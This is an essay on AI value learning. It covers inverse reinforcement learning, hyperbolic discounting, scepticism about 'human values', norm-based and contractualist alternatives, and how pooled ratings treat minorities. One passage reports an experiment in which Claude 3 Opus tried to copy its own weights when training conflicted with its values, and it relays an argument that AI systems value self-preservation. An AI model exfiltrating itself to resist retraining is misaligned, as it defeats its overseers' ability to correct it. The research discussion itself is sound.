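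Boltzmann rationality makes the error worse. Suppose Tom either prefers cake to no cake by one unit of value or prefers no cake by the same amount. The model predicts that he will choose the option he prefers about 73% of the time. If he eats cake on thirty nights in a row, the evidence favours a preference for cake by *e*³⁰, or more than ten trillion to one, so the assistant would be almost certain of a conclusion that is probably wrong.

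Psychologists have a better model of cases like Tom's. Many experiments suggest that people discount future rewards hyperbolically, so that a reward's present value is its size divided by 1 + *k* × delay, where *k* measures impatience. Suppose the cake is worth 6 to Tom when he eats it, feeling healthy the next day is worth 11 when it comes, and *k* is 1 per day. In the morning, twelve hours before he can eat the cake, it is worth 6/1.5 = 4 and feeling healthy is worth 11/2.5 = 4.4, so he vows not to eat it. At night, the cake is worth 6 and feeling healthy, now a day away, is worth 11/2 = 5.5, so he eats it. The usual model in IRL reduces value by the same proportion for each day of delay, so under that model his preference could not switch.

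### Working psychology or a theory of human nature?

The assistant can use the formula for hyperbolic discounting without assuming that the tendency is part of human nature. Machery might well count it as part of human nature if most people have it and evolution explains why, but the assistant doesn't rely on either fact. It needs a formula that fits Tom, and the value of *k* is his own. Someone with the same tastes and a *k* of 0.5 would keep the vow. If psychologists discovered that half of humanity discounts in some other way, Machery would have to stop counting hyperbolic discounting as part of human nature, but the assistant could just try both formulas on Tom.

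These are provisional psychological assumptions drawn from studies of other people. The assistant uses them to interpret Tom's behaviour and can drop them if they don't fit him. They are part of the method for learning values rather than part of what the assistant is trying to learn.

The formula still doesn't settle whether the assistant should buy cake. Psychologists can measure how impatient Tom is, but they can't measure whether his impatience is a mistake. Perhaps he sees clearly at night that life is short, and his morning vows are only guilt. Someone has to decide whether his vows or his appetite reflect his values. That decision is a normative assumption, and a theory of human nature would help little with it, because the vow and the appetite are equally human. Tom's own judgement may not settle it either, because Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people's judgements of their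 own values shift with things as trivial as the order of the questions.

A commenter on Armstrong's post hoped that biology could settle such matters. The post describes a very simple agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider flips a switch, after which it keeps pressing another. Flipping the switch may have overridden the agent's wishes, freed it from a constraint or changed what it enjoys, and we can't tell which even if we know its whole program. The commenter said that flipping the switch damages the agent if it lowers the agent's evolutionary fitness. This would make value learning depend on human nature again, but it is a poor test for people. A woman who enters a convent lowers her evolutionary fitness by giving up having children, but that doesn't mean anyone has damaged her.

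Armstrong and Mindermann give a stronger reason to think that human nature matters. Their result also applies to people trying to understand one another. Yet people constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. If most people have these assumptions because of evolution, the assumptions belong to human nature as Machery defines it, and a system that copied our judgements would be relying on human nature.

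I think that is probably true of some of them.

But the system could copy the judgements without anyone having analysed them, much as a child learns to tell when her father is joking. Some of the shared assumptions may also hold only within particular groups. Another commenter on the post thinks people interpret one another well only within groups of similar people, and the differences between American and Indian explanations of behaviour also suggest this.

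Even a correct judgement that Tom makes mistakes can be dangerous. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an agent trying to maximise a person's reward, and believing he pursues it badly, can often gain by taking over his behaviour. For example, the assistant might slip Tom a drug that makes him crave carrots. They say their formal model cannot yet represent a person's right to run his own life, so a designer would have to add that too.

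### When the model of behaviour is slightly wrong

Working psychology is never exactly right, so it matters how much a small error can distort what a system learns. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies this mathematically for the three most common models of behaviour in IRL. The model in which people behave optimally tolerates no error. Boltzmann rationality and a closely related model tolerate several kinds, but none of the three tolerates even a tiny error in the discount factor, the number by which a person multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay.

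Suppose, for example, that a woman's discount factor is 0.99 and the learner assumes 0.98. The learner could add to its estimate of her rewards a gain of 98 when she enters a room and a loss of 100 when she leaves it one step later. At 0.98 these cancel, since 0.98 × 100 = 98, so adding them doesn't change the behaviour the learner predicts. At her real discount factor, they add up to a loss of 1. If both were a thousand times larger, the loss would be 1,000, which could outweigh everything she cares about. The learner's estimate would fit her behaviour perfectly and be badly wrong about what she wants.

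This is a worst case, and a sensible learner would have no reason to add enormous loans to its estimate. Skalse and Abate show only that the learner has no guarantee of getting close to the truth. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors, but better models reduced them. That is encouraging for working psychology, because researchers can keep improving it.

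More recent work identifies particular things that a learner can get wrong, such as how a person ranks the options she doesn't choose. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still finding out how to get what she wants, such as a newcomer trying the cafés in a town. If we assume only that her choices become nearly as good as possible over time, we can eventually identify her favourite café, but in general we can't tell whether she prefers the second to the third. We could work out more by assuming Boltzmann rationality, under which she visits better cafés more often. But that also implies that she already knows exactly how good each café is, which a newcomer doesn't.

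A learner can also infer preferences that people don't have. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) discusses people who have to choose between options they can't rank. Someone with one free ticket and two equally deserving nieces may give it to the elder only because she phoned first. A system that assumes every choice reveals a preference would conclude that the giver favours her. The paper describes models in which people first rule out the options that are clearly worse, then choose among the rest by a secondary rule or partly at random.

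The problem also affects learning from ratings, which is how developers train chatbots. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score and assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four answers in which people prefer *b* to *d* 98% of the time, *d* to *c* 94% of the time and *c* to *b* 64% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. On the paper's measure of bias, people's choices favour *a* and *b* over *c* and *d*, but the best-fitting scores rate *a* and *b* lower on average. The example proves that the learned preference can be the reverse of the one in people's choices, but not that this happens often.

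### Inferring values that nobody has shown

A system that interpreted all of a person's behaviour correctly would still have no information about their attitude to things they have never encountered. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. The problem becomes more serious as systems become more capable, because they can then bring about more outcomes that nobody has faced before.

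De Font-Reaulx thinks the problem is much easier than it seems, because people want many things only as a means to other things. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is sure the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. He infers this from other things the cousin presumably values, such as his health. We can therefore work out some of a person's values from his other values, as well as from what he does.

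His formula defines an outcome's value as its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other outcomes the person cares about. Suppose Miriam gives flu a value of −10 and its absence 0, and believes that a vaccination would reduce her risk of flu from 15% to 5%. Her expected value is −10 × 0.05 = −0.5 with the vaccination and −10 × 0.15 = −1.5 without it, so the vaccination is worth 1 to her, even if she has never thought about its value. A learner that sees her getting vaccinated can also reason backwards and infer that she wants to avoid flu.

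An ordinary utility function omits this structure. It can represent that Miriam values being vaccinated, but not that she values it because of the flu. An IRL system might then infer that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself, and keep booking her vaccinations against diseases she has already had. De Font-Reaulx wants learners to represent a person's beliefs about what leads to what, so that they can also infer why the person wants something.

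This formula isn't specific to humans. It would also work for a dog that wants its lead because it wants a walk, or for an intelligent alien with strange tastes. In the scorpion example, though, de Font-Reaulx has never observed Macron's cousin, so his confidence that the cousin values his health must come from knowing what people are generally like. This is a good starting assumption about a stranger, but a system should give it up if the stranger turns out to keep scorpions as pets. As the system learns more about one person, it can replace assumptions about people in general with facts about that person.

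The structure of values also gives some support to the weak-willed explanation of Tom. If he takes the stairs, has given up smoking and reads about blood pressure, then his vow, unlike the nightly cake, fits with the rest of his life. But this structure can't rule out that someone has the opposite values and consistently acts against them. An anti-rational Miriam who gave flu a value of +10 would give vaccination a value of −1, and would get vaccinated because it was the worse option. Her values would fit together just as well with every sign reversed. De Font-Reaulx avoids this problem by making the modest assumption that people pursue what they value reasonably well.

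A person's values may also affect which possibilities she considers at all. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Sara Aronowitz argues that values can lie in how someone divides up the space of possibilities, as well as in the rewards or expected values she represents. An honest cashier, for instance, may never think of the money in the till as something she could take. A learner that gave her a list of options including theft, and estimated how strongly she disliked theft, would misdescribe her honesty even if it predicted all her choices. Aronowitz's point applies to other animals as well as humans, so it too makes value learning harder without making it depend on human nature.

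### Testing a learner without shared psychology

The four explanations of Tom predict equally well, so better predictions would not show that a learner can do without assumptions about human psychology. Researchers would have to test the learner on people whose wants they already knew. For example, they could pay volunteers to collect certain tokens in a game, hide the payments from the learner, and have it work them out from how each person played. One version of the learner would have only general assumptions about agents, and another would also have the findings of human psychology. If the first did as well as the second, even with tired, hurried and unusually impulsive players, assumptions about shared human psychology would be unnecessary for that kind of task.

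The same learner should also be able to recover the goals of nonhuman agents, such as a chess program with a planted weakness. If it succeeded with the volunteers but failed with the program, its supposedly general assumptions were probably specific to humans.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) comes fairly close to such a test. Researchers gave language models personas with intended preferences, then used the models' choices to infer both their preferences and their imperfections in decision-making. This joint approach generally predicted new choices better than assuming that the language models acted optimally on the intended preferences. However, the results suggest that the personas distinguished broad priorities more reliably than they reproduced the exact balance between them, so the researchers can't be sure that a model has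 the intended preferences. Language models may also have picked up human habits from human writing.

Token experiments would also leave out what makes Tom a difficult case, because nobody pays him to want one thing rather than another. Researchers could stop his cake deliveries for six months and then ask whether he was glad. His answer would be useful evidence only if they had already decided to trust it over his opinion at night. If the learner with human psychology did better in all these tests, designers should use it. Premise (2) would still be false, because the learner's estimate would be right or wrong about Tom, whatever most other people want.

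## The view that there are no human values to learn

Even a system that only has to be right about Tom can't be right unless there is a fact about what he values. The third response depends on there being such a fact. The fourth response is to deny that there is one and accept the argument's conclusion that an ambitious value learner has no target.

Alexey Turchin, of the Science for Life Extension Foundation, has argued at length that human values are useful descriptions rather than real objects, and that people working on AI safety should either replace the idea or use it very cautiously. An earlier survey he wrote with Denkenberger, *What AI Safety Researchers Have Written About the Nature of Human Values*, collected the theories of 22 authors up to the beginning of 2019. Some of these authors think values exist somewhere in the brain, whether or not anyone can find them. Others think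 values appear only in behaviour, such as choosing or approving, so the method of learning values partly defines what they are. Turchin and Denkenberger concluded that the nature of human values is hard to define.

The survey alone doesn't support this stronger conclusion. Physicians had many rival theories of fever before they knew about infection, but their patients really were ill. Turchin needs separate reasons to think there are no human values to find, and he offers several.

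### Values as descriptions

If a programmer gives an agent a utility function, that function exists no matter who studies the agent. Turchin thinks a person is more like a mountain with several summits, which we could describe as one, two or three mountains, depending on how much detail we want.

The comparison supports a weaker conclusion than his. Mapmakers can choose how many mountains to count but not where the cliffs are, and two maps with different counts may keep a climber equally safe. Similarly, one psychologist may say that a man values his garden, and another that he values being outdoors and growing things. On either description, a system should not pave over his flower beds. The choice between descriptions matters only when both fit everything people have done so far but call for different actions next, as the two voting rules did in Ann's town.

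Turchin accepts that we can't describe people however we like. If someone says she prefers apples to oranges, it is a fact that she says so at that moment. But he doubts that a deeper level of "true values" produces such statements. He thinks such values would exist only if we could find a region of the brain that contained them as explicit rules. This is a strange requirement, since a person can speak French even though nobody can find a region of her brain that contains it as explicit rules.

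There is also some evidence that the brain itself represents values. Luke Muehlhauser reports more than a dozen studies in which parts of the brain in humans and other primates encode the value of different goods on a common scale. A signal for how much someone wants a snack is very different from her view of justice, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that values exist only in an observer's description.

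If this argument worked, it would count against any target, because no estimate can be wrong if all descriptions are equally good. Turchin doesn't show that they are. His point fits better with the attitude of a commenter on *Don’t use the phrase “human values”*, who deliberately uses an underdefined term as a placeholder for something they hope to understand better later.

### Different methods, different answers

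Turchin lists five sources of information about someone's values: what she says, what she thinks privately, what she feels, what she does and what a brain scan might detect. He argues that they don't all lead to the same values, though he understands value learning to assume that they do. People tend to say what makes them look good, and they also misread themselves. In one experiment the survey mentions, participants explained why they preferred faces they had not chosen.

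Turchin's most striking evidence is about behaviour. In 1973 the psychologists Darley and Batson watched theology students on their way to give a sermon come across a man lying in their path. About 10% of the students in a hurry stopped to help, compared with 63% of those with time to spare. Turchin also cites Ross and Nisbett's conclusion that someone's traits or past behaviour predict what she will do in a new situation with a correlation of at most about 0.3, which would account for only 9% of the variation between people.

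These figures are a problem for a system that watches someone for an afternoon and then extrapolates, but they don't show that the hurried students had no values. Students who walked past may have cared about the man and also about the people waiting for them, and a learner that knew they were late could take this into account.

When methods disagree, the designer can choose one of them. Armstrong, for example, suggested treating feelings of regret as evidence of what a person really wants. Turchin and Denkenberger reply that someone might have a disorder that made her regret everything, in which case her regret would not be evidence of what she wants. In *Learning values, or defining them?*, Armstrong recommends examining the chosen procedure closely and treating the "true" values behind it as non-existent. Designers then notice problems they would otherwise miss. For instance, if we define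 winning a match by the official result, then a team that cheats with the referee's help has won, and we have to ask whether we can accept that definition.

So disagreement between methods is evidence against a single target that they all measure, but a designer can still define a target by one method and accept its faults. Turchin also makes a more worrying claim, that a clever interviewer could extract almost any value system from a person by choosing and ordering the questions. If that were true, it would count against every target based on what people say, because the answers would be the interviewer's. The evidence supports a much weaker claim. The order of questions can shift people's answers, but nobody has found an order that makes parents want their children to suffer. It would still be unwise to rely on people's answers being this stable if the interviewer were an AI system much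 better at asking leading questions than any pollster.

### Divided people

Turchin also doubts that a person is unified enough to have a set of values. He describes a "democracy of values", in which desires come and go and each choice reflects the ones that prevail at the time. Two strong desires may cancel out. If a woman badly wants cake but wants just as badly to stick to a diet, she may do nothing, and someone watching her would learn about neither desire.

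The survey includes a sharper example from Armstrong. A man doesn't want to live beyond a hundred, but in every year of his life he will want to survive until the next. On his hundredth birthday he can't have both, and no consistent ranking of lifespans fits everything he wants. This counts against giving him a single utility function, but not against a learning target that includes the conflict. A doctor treating him at ninety-nine would want to know about both wishes.

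The doctor still has to act despite the conflict between the man's values. Turchin thinks that choosing between one's own values is a kind of moral work, and that a machine that did it for us would take away part of the meaning of life. That is a good reason for a system to tell the man about the conflict and let him decide, but hardly a reason to think he has no values, since he would then have nothing to decide between.

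Turchin's observation that values change with age is also an objection only to learning one fixed set of values. The same is true of the complaint that people disagree. An essay in Noema objected that there is no universal agreement on one conception of the good life. *Human-Compatible AI*, a later piece in the magazine, reports that Stuart Russell thought the essay attacked a straw man.

### Scepticism about values and scepticism about human nature

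Turchin's doubts have little to do with those of Hull and other sceptics about human nature. Their doubts are mostly about variation between people and about what makes an organism human, whereas Turchin asks whether anything inside a single person deserves to be called "values". Someone could accept either kind of scepticism without the other.

Someone who thinks that humans have nothing in common except their ancestry can still know that her brother wants his ashes scattered at sea. Smart and colleagues take a similar position about whole societies. They complain that alignment research has borrowed from economics what the anthropologist David Graeber called an "extremely simple model of human nature". Of the 94 papers they reviewed, they count 87% as using utility maximisation and 90% as treating values as measurable. They still regard values as a core part of how societies organise themselves,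 and want researchers to describe them as anthropologists do, in the setting where people live by them. By their count, only 3% of the papers do this.

The first two figures are fairly reliable, because pairs of readers gave the same answer well over 80% of the time. The last is much less reliable, because readers agreed only 53% of the time on whether a paper's description of values was "thick" (tied to a social setting) or "thin".

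Smart and colleagues also go too far when they say that anyone who optimises preferences is committed to believing that values are individual, static and rational. Someone can optimise preferences without believing this, just as a hiker can use a flat map without believing that the earth is flat. Their claim about the resulting systems is stronger, because a system trained on a single score will trade everything off against everything else, whatever its designers believe.

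It is also possible to accept human nature and reject values. Machery's list of common, evolved traits would still include walking on two legs and jumping at loud noises if nobody valued anything. A sceptic about values may even need human nature. Turchin doubts that people's stated values are real because of general human tendencies, such as giving in to social pressure and inventing flattering reasons for one's actions. Machery would count these tendencies as part of human nature if they are common because of evolution.

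This means there are now two separate ways to reach the conclusion of the four-premise argument. The third response blocks only the one that goes through human nature, and a proof that Machery was right would also block only that one.

Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, describe the alignment problem as aligning AI systems with "an appropriate set of values". A third possible doubt is that humans have values, but not the appropriate ones.

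### Norms, agreements and contracts

Turchin suggests that AI systems act on wants and commands instead of human values, because he finds them much easier to identify. He can tell from his cat's miaow whether she wants food, an open door or a cuddle, but working out her values would be far harder. However, Soares used the command "cure cancer" to show how much a command leaves out. Turchin also recommends more research on confining AI systems and limiting what they can do. The more developed replacements for human values come from people who don't share his scepticism, although a sceptic could borrow them.

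In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise what they call the preferentist approach, which treats human values as preferences and tries to satisfy as many of them as possible. They think people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and that these preferences vary with context. They would therefore align each AI system with norms suited to its social role, and a general-purpose assistant with the ideal of a good assistant. There would be many systems, each following norms that the people affected had agreed on, instead of one powerful system serving humanity's combined preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say they don't mean any of their arguments to be decisive.

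*Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) gives the example of a hospital. Nurses may learn to care for the whole patient and speak up for them, while physicians may concentrate on diagnosis and treatment. Both accept principles such as respecting a patient's autonomy and doing no harm. A system trained on the pooled preferences of all the staff could miss the differences between the two roles, but one designed for nurses could follow nurses' norms.

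Role norms might even help with Tom. Suppose shopping assistants follow the norm that a customer's standing instruction holds until he cancels it, and that a cancellation takes effect the next day. Tom's assistant would then keep to his morning vow and refuse his request for cake at eleven at night, without anyone having to work out whether the vow or the appetite represented the real Tom.

The approach also changes what designers ask people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that current training does not distinguish judgements about a particular norm from preferences all things considered. Someone who reads two reviews of her poem may prefer the flattering one but judge the other more honest. A designer who wants an honest assistant should ask her which review is more honest, rather than which she prefers.

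*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) develops the idea of agreement. Contractualists hold that people should act on terms that everyone concerned would agree to. Working out these terms for every decision would be far too slow, so the paper proposes that AI systems use faster approximations, as people seem to do. For example, a driver who wants to turn round in a stranger's driveway follows the usual custom instead of imagining a negotiation with the owner. The paper claims that this approach avoids domination, in which one party imposes its view on the others.

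In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) would include AI systems among the parties to a social contract. She compares present alignment methods to telling an intelligent being to adopt your values or be destroyed. She thinks this threat works only if the system values its own preservation and people can keep the upper hand permanently. In her view, AI systems already value their own preservation, but people will not always have the upper hand. She considers two alternatives. AI systems might discover the same moral values we have, or both sides might keep to a "Synthetic Social Contract" because both gain from it. She thinks the first alternative is possible but would fail if people went on controlling the systems by force.

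Sekatskaya's main evidence is an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues with Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024. In one setting, the model had an opportunity to copy its own weights elsewhere. It tried to do so between 35% and 80% of the time when it had information about training that conflicted with its values, and 0.5% of the time when it did not. The difference is large, but the researchers set up the situation for the purpose. The model's reasoning, as she quotes it, also expresses worry about losing its values, which is not quite the same as wanting to survive.

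### Do values come back in?

All of these replacements need somebody to choose the norms or the parties, and that choice may bring back the judgement the sceptic hoped to avoid. For example, under one rule Tom's cancellations take effect the next day, but a late-night bakery would prefer a rule that always follows the latest instruction. Anyone who chooses the delay presumably thinks people are better served by what they decide in the morning. The designer is then judging whether Tom's vow or his appetite matters more, and is making that judgement for every customer.

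Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see the problem and ask whose judgements should settle the norms. Their answer is that the people affected should negotiate. But the negotiators also need a standard for a good agreement. Suppose an AI system manages a block of flats where Ben, Carla and Dev disagree about how late people may play music. Dev works early shifts. They rate two rules out of ten:

| | Ben | Carla | Dev | Total |
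|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music until midnight | 9 | 9 | 1 | 19 |
| Music until ten | 6 | 6 | 5 | 17 |

If the best agreement is the one with the greatest total benefit, the system should allow music until midnight. If the best agreement is the one that nobody could reasonably reject, the system should probably choose ten o'clock, because Dev has a much stronger complaint about midnight than the others have about ten. *Resource Rational Contractualism* mentions both standards as candidates. To choose between them, somebody has to decide how much one person's sleep matters compared with two people's evenings. The system also can't begin without information about the three neighbours' values, because the ratings it uses are reports of what they care about.

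Who is included matters just as much. Li describes a study by Bergman and colleagues in which members of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI systems, and their rules differed from those of developers. She warns that alignment by participation could favour societies and groups that already have the means to organise discussions. Much current research consults very few people. Only 29 of the papers that Smart and colleagues reviewed gave the number of people who had rated a model's answers, and that number was usually below 100. Some researchers now use other language models as judges because human raters are slow and expensive.

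Sekatskaya's contract is between agents that respond to reasons. Taken literally, this condition could include an advanced chatbot and exclude a newborn baby or someone with severe dementia. A guardian could negotiate for the baby, but she would need some idea of what is good for babies. Turchin raises a similar difficulty for value learning. He asks whether coma patients and unborn children count as humans, and observes that changing the definition could change the result. His preferred replacements have the same problem, since somebody still has to decide whose commands a system obeys.

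A sceptic can reply that choosing rules is different from discovering values. Suppose a town votes for a speed limit of 20 miles an hour. One resident voted for her children's safety, another for a quieter street, and a third because his wife asked him to. A self-driving car can obey or break the limit even if there is no fact about what the town values. The car's target is the result of a public vote, which anyone can check. The residents made judgements when they voted, but they made them openly and can reverse them next year, whereas a value learner would have made them on the residents' behalf. The record of their votes cannot settle whether they ought to have chosen that limit.

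This is a good reply, and it requires only what Turchin already grants, that people accept some things and object to others. It works less well if the car's manufacturer used a very persuasive AI system to influence the vote. We would naturally explain why that would be wrong by saying that the residents had accepted something they didn't want. The sceptic would then have to admit that what people want can differ from what they agree to.

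Rules also don't cover every case. If the car were carrying a dying passenger along an empty road, and the town had never voted on emergencies, the car could speed up only by guessing what the residents would want. A sceptic can consistently prefer a car that never makes such guesses, but must then accept that it will keep to 20 miles an hour on the way to hospital.

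## Values held by a minority

If a value learner took human nature, in Machery's sense, as its target, the target would leave out every value that most people lack, however much it matters to those who hold it. People with unusual values would then be worse off than residents who vote against a town's 20 mph speed limit and lose, since those residents' votes are counted and they can campaign again the next year.

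### Traits that come in two forms

This rule excludes more than values held by a minority, because Machery also leaves out traits that differ between the sexes, such as preferences about partners. Even if every adult had such preferences, a system that aimed at human nature would ignore them wherever the sexes differ. Under a strict head count, only men's preferences would qualify, because slightly more than half of the people now alive are male, but that is clearly not what Machery means by "most".

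In his 2008 article, Machery considers including these preferences by defining human nature as every trait that humans have because of evolution, whether most people have it or only some group does. His own comparison with bird guides supports this definition, as the philosophers Paul Griffiths and Karola Stotz pressed him to recognise. A guide to ducks usually shows the bright male and the brown female separately, and may add pictures of birds from particular regions. Machery calls the broader definition "perfectly coherent" and admits in a footnote that he is strongly attracted to it. He rejects it on pragmatic grounds, because he wants a notion that picks out what people have in common.

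That may be a good reason for a researcher to reserve the phrase "human nature" for common traits, but not for a designer to leave the other traits out of an AI system's target. A psychologist can study similarities this year and sex differences the next, but an AI system has no reason to return to values that its target omits.

### The exchange between Lewens and Machery

In his 2012 article *Human Nature: The Very Idea*, Tim Lewens criticised the restriction to widespread traits. Machery's reply, published the same year, reports the objection that the restriction is arbitrary and the pragmatic reason for it weak. Lewens also observed that scientists who study the evolution of behaviour seem happy to count traits found in only one sex as part of human nature, such as the cues that matter to men when they choose a partner. He thought biology supports only an extremely permissive notion of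 human nature, which covers the reliable dispositions of the whole species and offers no ethical guidance about enhancing people.

Machery conceded that his pragmatic reason was weak, and offered a better one. If the nature of chimpanzees includes the distinctive traits of males and females, it would be arbitrary to exclude the distinctive traits of populations that evolved in different parts of Africa. If we include the traits of large populations, we have no good reason to exclude those of smaller ones, down to families. Machery thinks that a notion of human nature that covers the inherited peculiarities of every family is too inclusive to be useful.

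He does not deny that males and females have natures. In his view, the nature of human males is what is typical of humans plus what is distinctive of males. Psychologists call this an inheritance hierarchy. Poodles, similarly, have the typical features of dogs plus some of their own.

Someone might reply that the sexes differ from regional populations because both sexes live everywhere the species does. Machery answers that this reply tempts us only because we already connect human nature with what is widespread, in which case we should simply require traits to be widespread. I think Machery's answer is too quick. A species that lost all its females would die out within a generation, but it could survive losing a regional population. Because of this biological difference, distinguishing the sexes from regional populations would not be arbitrary. But the distinction would only help include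 traits of males and females in human nature, not a value that one person in fifty holds.

Ramsey (2012), in *How Human Nature Can Inform Human Enhancement*, a commentary on the same article by Lewens, says that Machery "bites the bullet" about minority traits. Ramsey's own account defines human nature as a pattern of traits across possible human lives, so it includes uncommon traits. He considers the objection that this includes far too much, such as driving on the right in North America and on the left in Australia, neither of which seems to be part of human nature. He replies that human nature includes the pattern by which people who grow up in a given place learn to drive on a given side, rather than the habit itself, and that a dog or a chimpanzee given the same lessons would almost certainly not learn to do so. A rare value would likewise belong to human nature as part of a pattern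 linking it to the circumstances in which people acquire it. A value learner could use the pattern to predict who holds the value, but would still need to know how much weight to give that value.

Machery's argument about families should also worry a designer much less than a biologist. A biologist who moves from the species to the sexes, then to populations and families, can no longer describe the species briefly. But a designer can keep narrowing to a single person, whose values are a useful target and the one the third response recommends.

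### One solitary islander

Suppose an AI system plans transport for an island with forty residents. Thirty-nine of them like company, as most people do. The fortieth, Nell, moved there to be alone and would be content to see another person twice a year. The system has to decide whether a new ferry should stop at her cove, which would save a few hikers a ten-minute walk.

If the designer leaves solitude out of the target, the system gives Nell's solitude no weight. The ferry then stops at the cove to save the hikers ten minutes, and it would stop there even to save one hiker ten seconds. RogerDearnaley's partial ordering is slightly gentler, because it leaves some outcomes unranked and lets the system choose among them. But the system would have no reason to choose the outcome Nell wants, and any small convenience that people agree about could decide the matter against her.

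The system might instead treat Nell's wish as an error. It might reason that humans want company, so perhaps Nell wants it too and is bad at getting it, and the ferry should bring her visitors. This would sometimes be right, since some people who ask to be left alone are depressed. But evidence that Nell is mistaken about what she wants would have to come from Nell herself, such as how cheerful she is in winter and whether she enjoyed past visits, and not from the preferences of her thirty-nine neighbours.

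Machery's account does not support this treatment, because he says nothing is wrong with a person who lacks a typical trait. Ordinary training on human ratings comes closer to it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the usual methods treat raters as interchangeable and conflicting ratings as noisy observations of a single truth. If thirty-nine residents approve of the ferry stop and Nell does not, a model built on that assumption treats her answer as a mistake.

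A designer could also protect Nell's solitude through a value her neighbours do hold. None of them wants to live as she does, but most probably think a harmless neighbour should be able to live as she likes. RogerDearnaley includes fairness and a certain amount of freedom among evolved human values. A system that aimed only at such shared values could therefore keep the ferry away from the cove. It would still have to learn Nell's values as evidence of what she wants, even though they are not part of its target.

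For a target made up of shared values, protection seems clearly better than omission or correction. It also explains why the system should help Nell but not a resident who enjoys frightening children, although his taste may be just as rare. But it protects Nell only as far as her neighbours' idea of tolerance extends. For centuries, many people who cared about fairness saw nothing unfair in imprisoning men who loved other men. A system that learned fairness from those people might well have learned that exception too.

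RogerDearnaley acknowledges that he did not specify what to do if, say, 96–98% of humans genetically share certain values and the other 2–4% have different alleles (versions of a gene). In a population of eight billion, 2–4% is 160 to 320 million people. Judging by politics, a commenter on the proposal thought the split was closer to half and half for values that people can't each satisfy separately. Elections are poor evidence about genes, but they suggest that a target restricted to values nearly everyone shares would leave out much of what people argue about.

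Suppose Nell's love of solitude does come from a rare allele. Machery might say that people who carry it have their own nature, as males and females do. Suppose also that Owen, who lives in the next cove, wants to be alone just as much because he grew up in a lighthouse. It would be very strange for the ferry to avoid her cove and stop at his. A rule that protects harmless ways of life treats Nell and Owen alike, whereas a target that accommodated only genetic minorities would not.

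### How widely people share values

The fewer values people disagree about, the less this problem matters. The best-known evidence of agreement comes from a study of 60 societies that Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse published in 2019. They searched anthropologists' accounts for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting what other people already possess. In 961 of the 962 cases where the accounts recorded a moral judgement, people considered the behaviour good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired a man for stealing openly, because it showed that he wasn't afraid of anyone.

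In 2024 Curry, Mark Alfano and Marc Cheong extended this work to 256 societies by using a computer to search anthropologists' writings for words associated with each of the seven values. They again found the values in most societies. The method covers far more text than human readers could, but it is cruder, because researchers can't always tell from a count of words about bravery whether people praised it.

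Neither study is good evidence about minorities. An anthropologist who writes that the people of an island admire generosity describes the prevailing view there, and someone like Nell would rarely appear in the account. People who agree that all seven kinds of behaviour are good may also disagree about which matters most when two of them conflict, as bravery and respect for property did on Chuuk.

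In 2011 the psychologists Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz compared people's value priorities in several large international surveys, one of which covered 67 countries. They found that priorities differed far more among people within a country than between countries. Giving an AI a separate set of target values for each country would therefore leave most of the disagreement in place and would not do justice to minorities.

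These results are compatible with Curry's. People nearly everywhere approve of the same broad kinds of behaviour, but even neighbours differ in how much each kind matters to them. A woman who would leave her village for a better job and her brother who would never leave may both value family and success. A target that lists both values correctly could still be wrong about what either sibling should do.

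### Whose answer wins when a system pools ratings

A minority's values can still lose out when a system learns from people's own ratings instead of an account of human nature, because the system has to combine those ratings.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Its developers ask users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. Richer students gain slightly, but poorer students may never find out how they could afford college.

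Suppose the information takes one unit of benefit from each of 80 richer students and gives twenty units to each of 20 poorer students. Together the students would gain 320 units, but four in five ratings would count against the information. Such a rating records which answer someone prefers, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

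When there are more than two possible answers, pooled ratings do not simply follow the majority. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her elderly mother should move in with her, and raters compare three answers:

- A advises her to take her mother in.
- B sets out the considerations on both sides.
- C declines to discuss family matters.

Out of every hundred raters, 60 prefer answer A to B and B to C. The other 40 dislike chatbots that tell people what to do, and they prefer B to C and C to A. A beats each of the other answers by 60 to 40. But the Borda count, a voting rule, gives an answer two points for each rater who ranks it first and one point for each who ranks it second. A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40, so B wins.

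Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, which ranks each answer by its win rate averaged over the answers it could face. The standard method is the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts people's choices from a score for each answer. Training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted average win rate matches its actual one. An answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted average, so the scores must end up in the same order as the actual averages.

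In the example, the actual averages are 60% for A, 70% for B and 20% for C. The best-fitting scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. With these scores, the model predicts that only 42% of raters prefer A to B, although 60% of them do.

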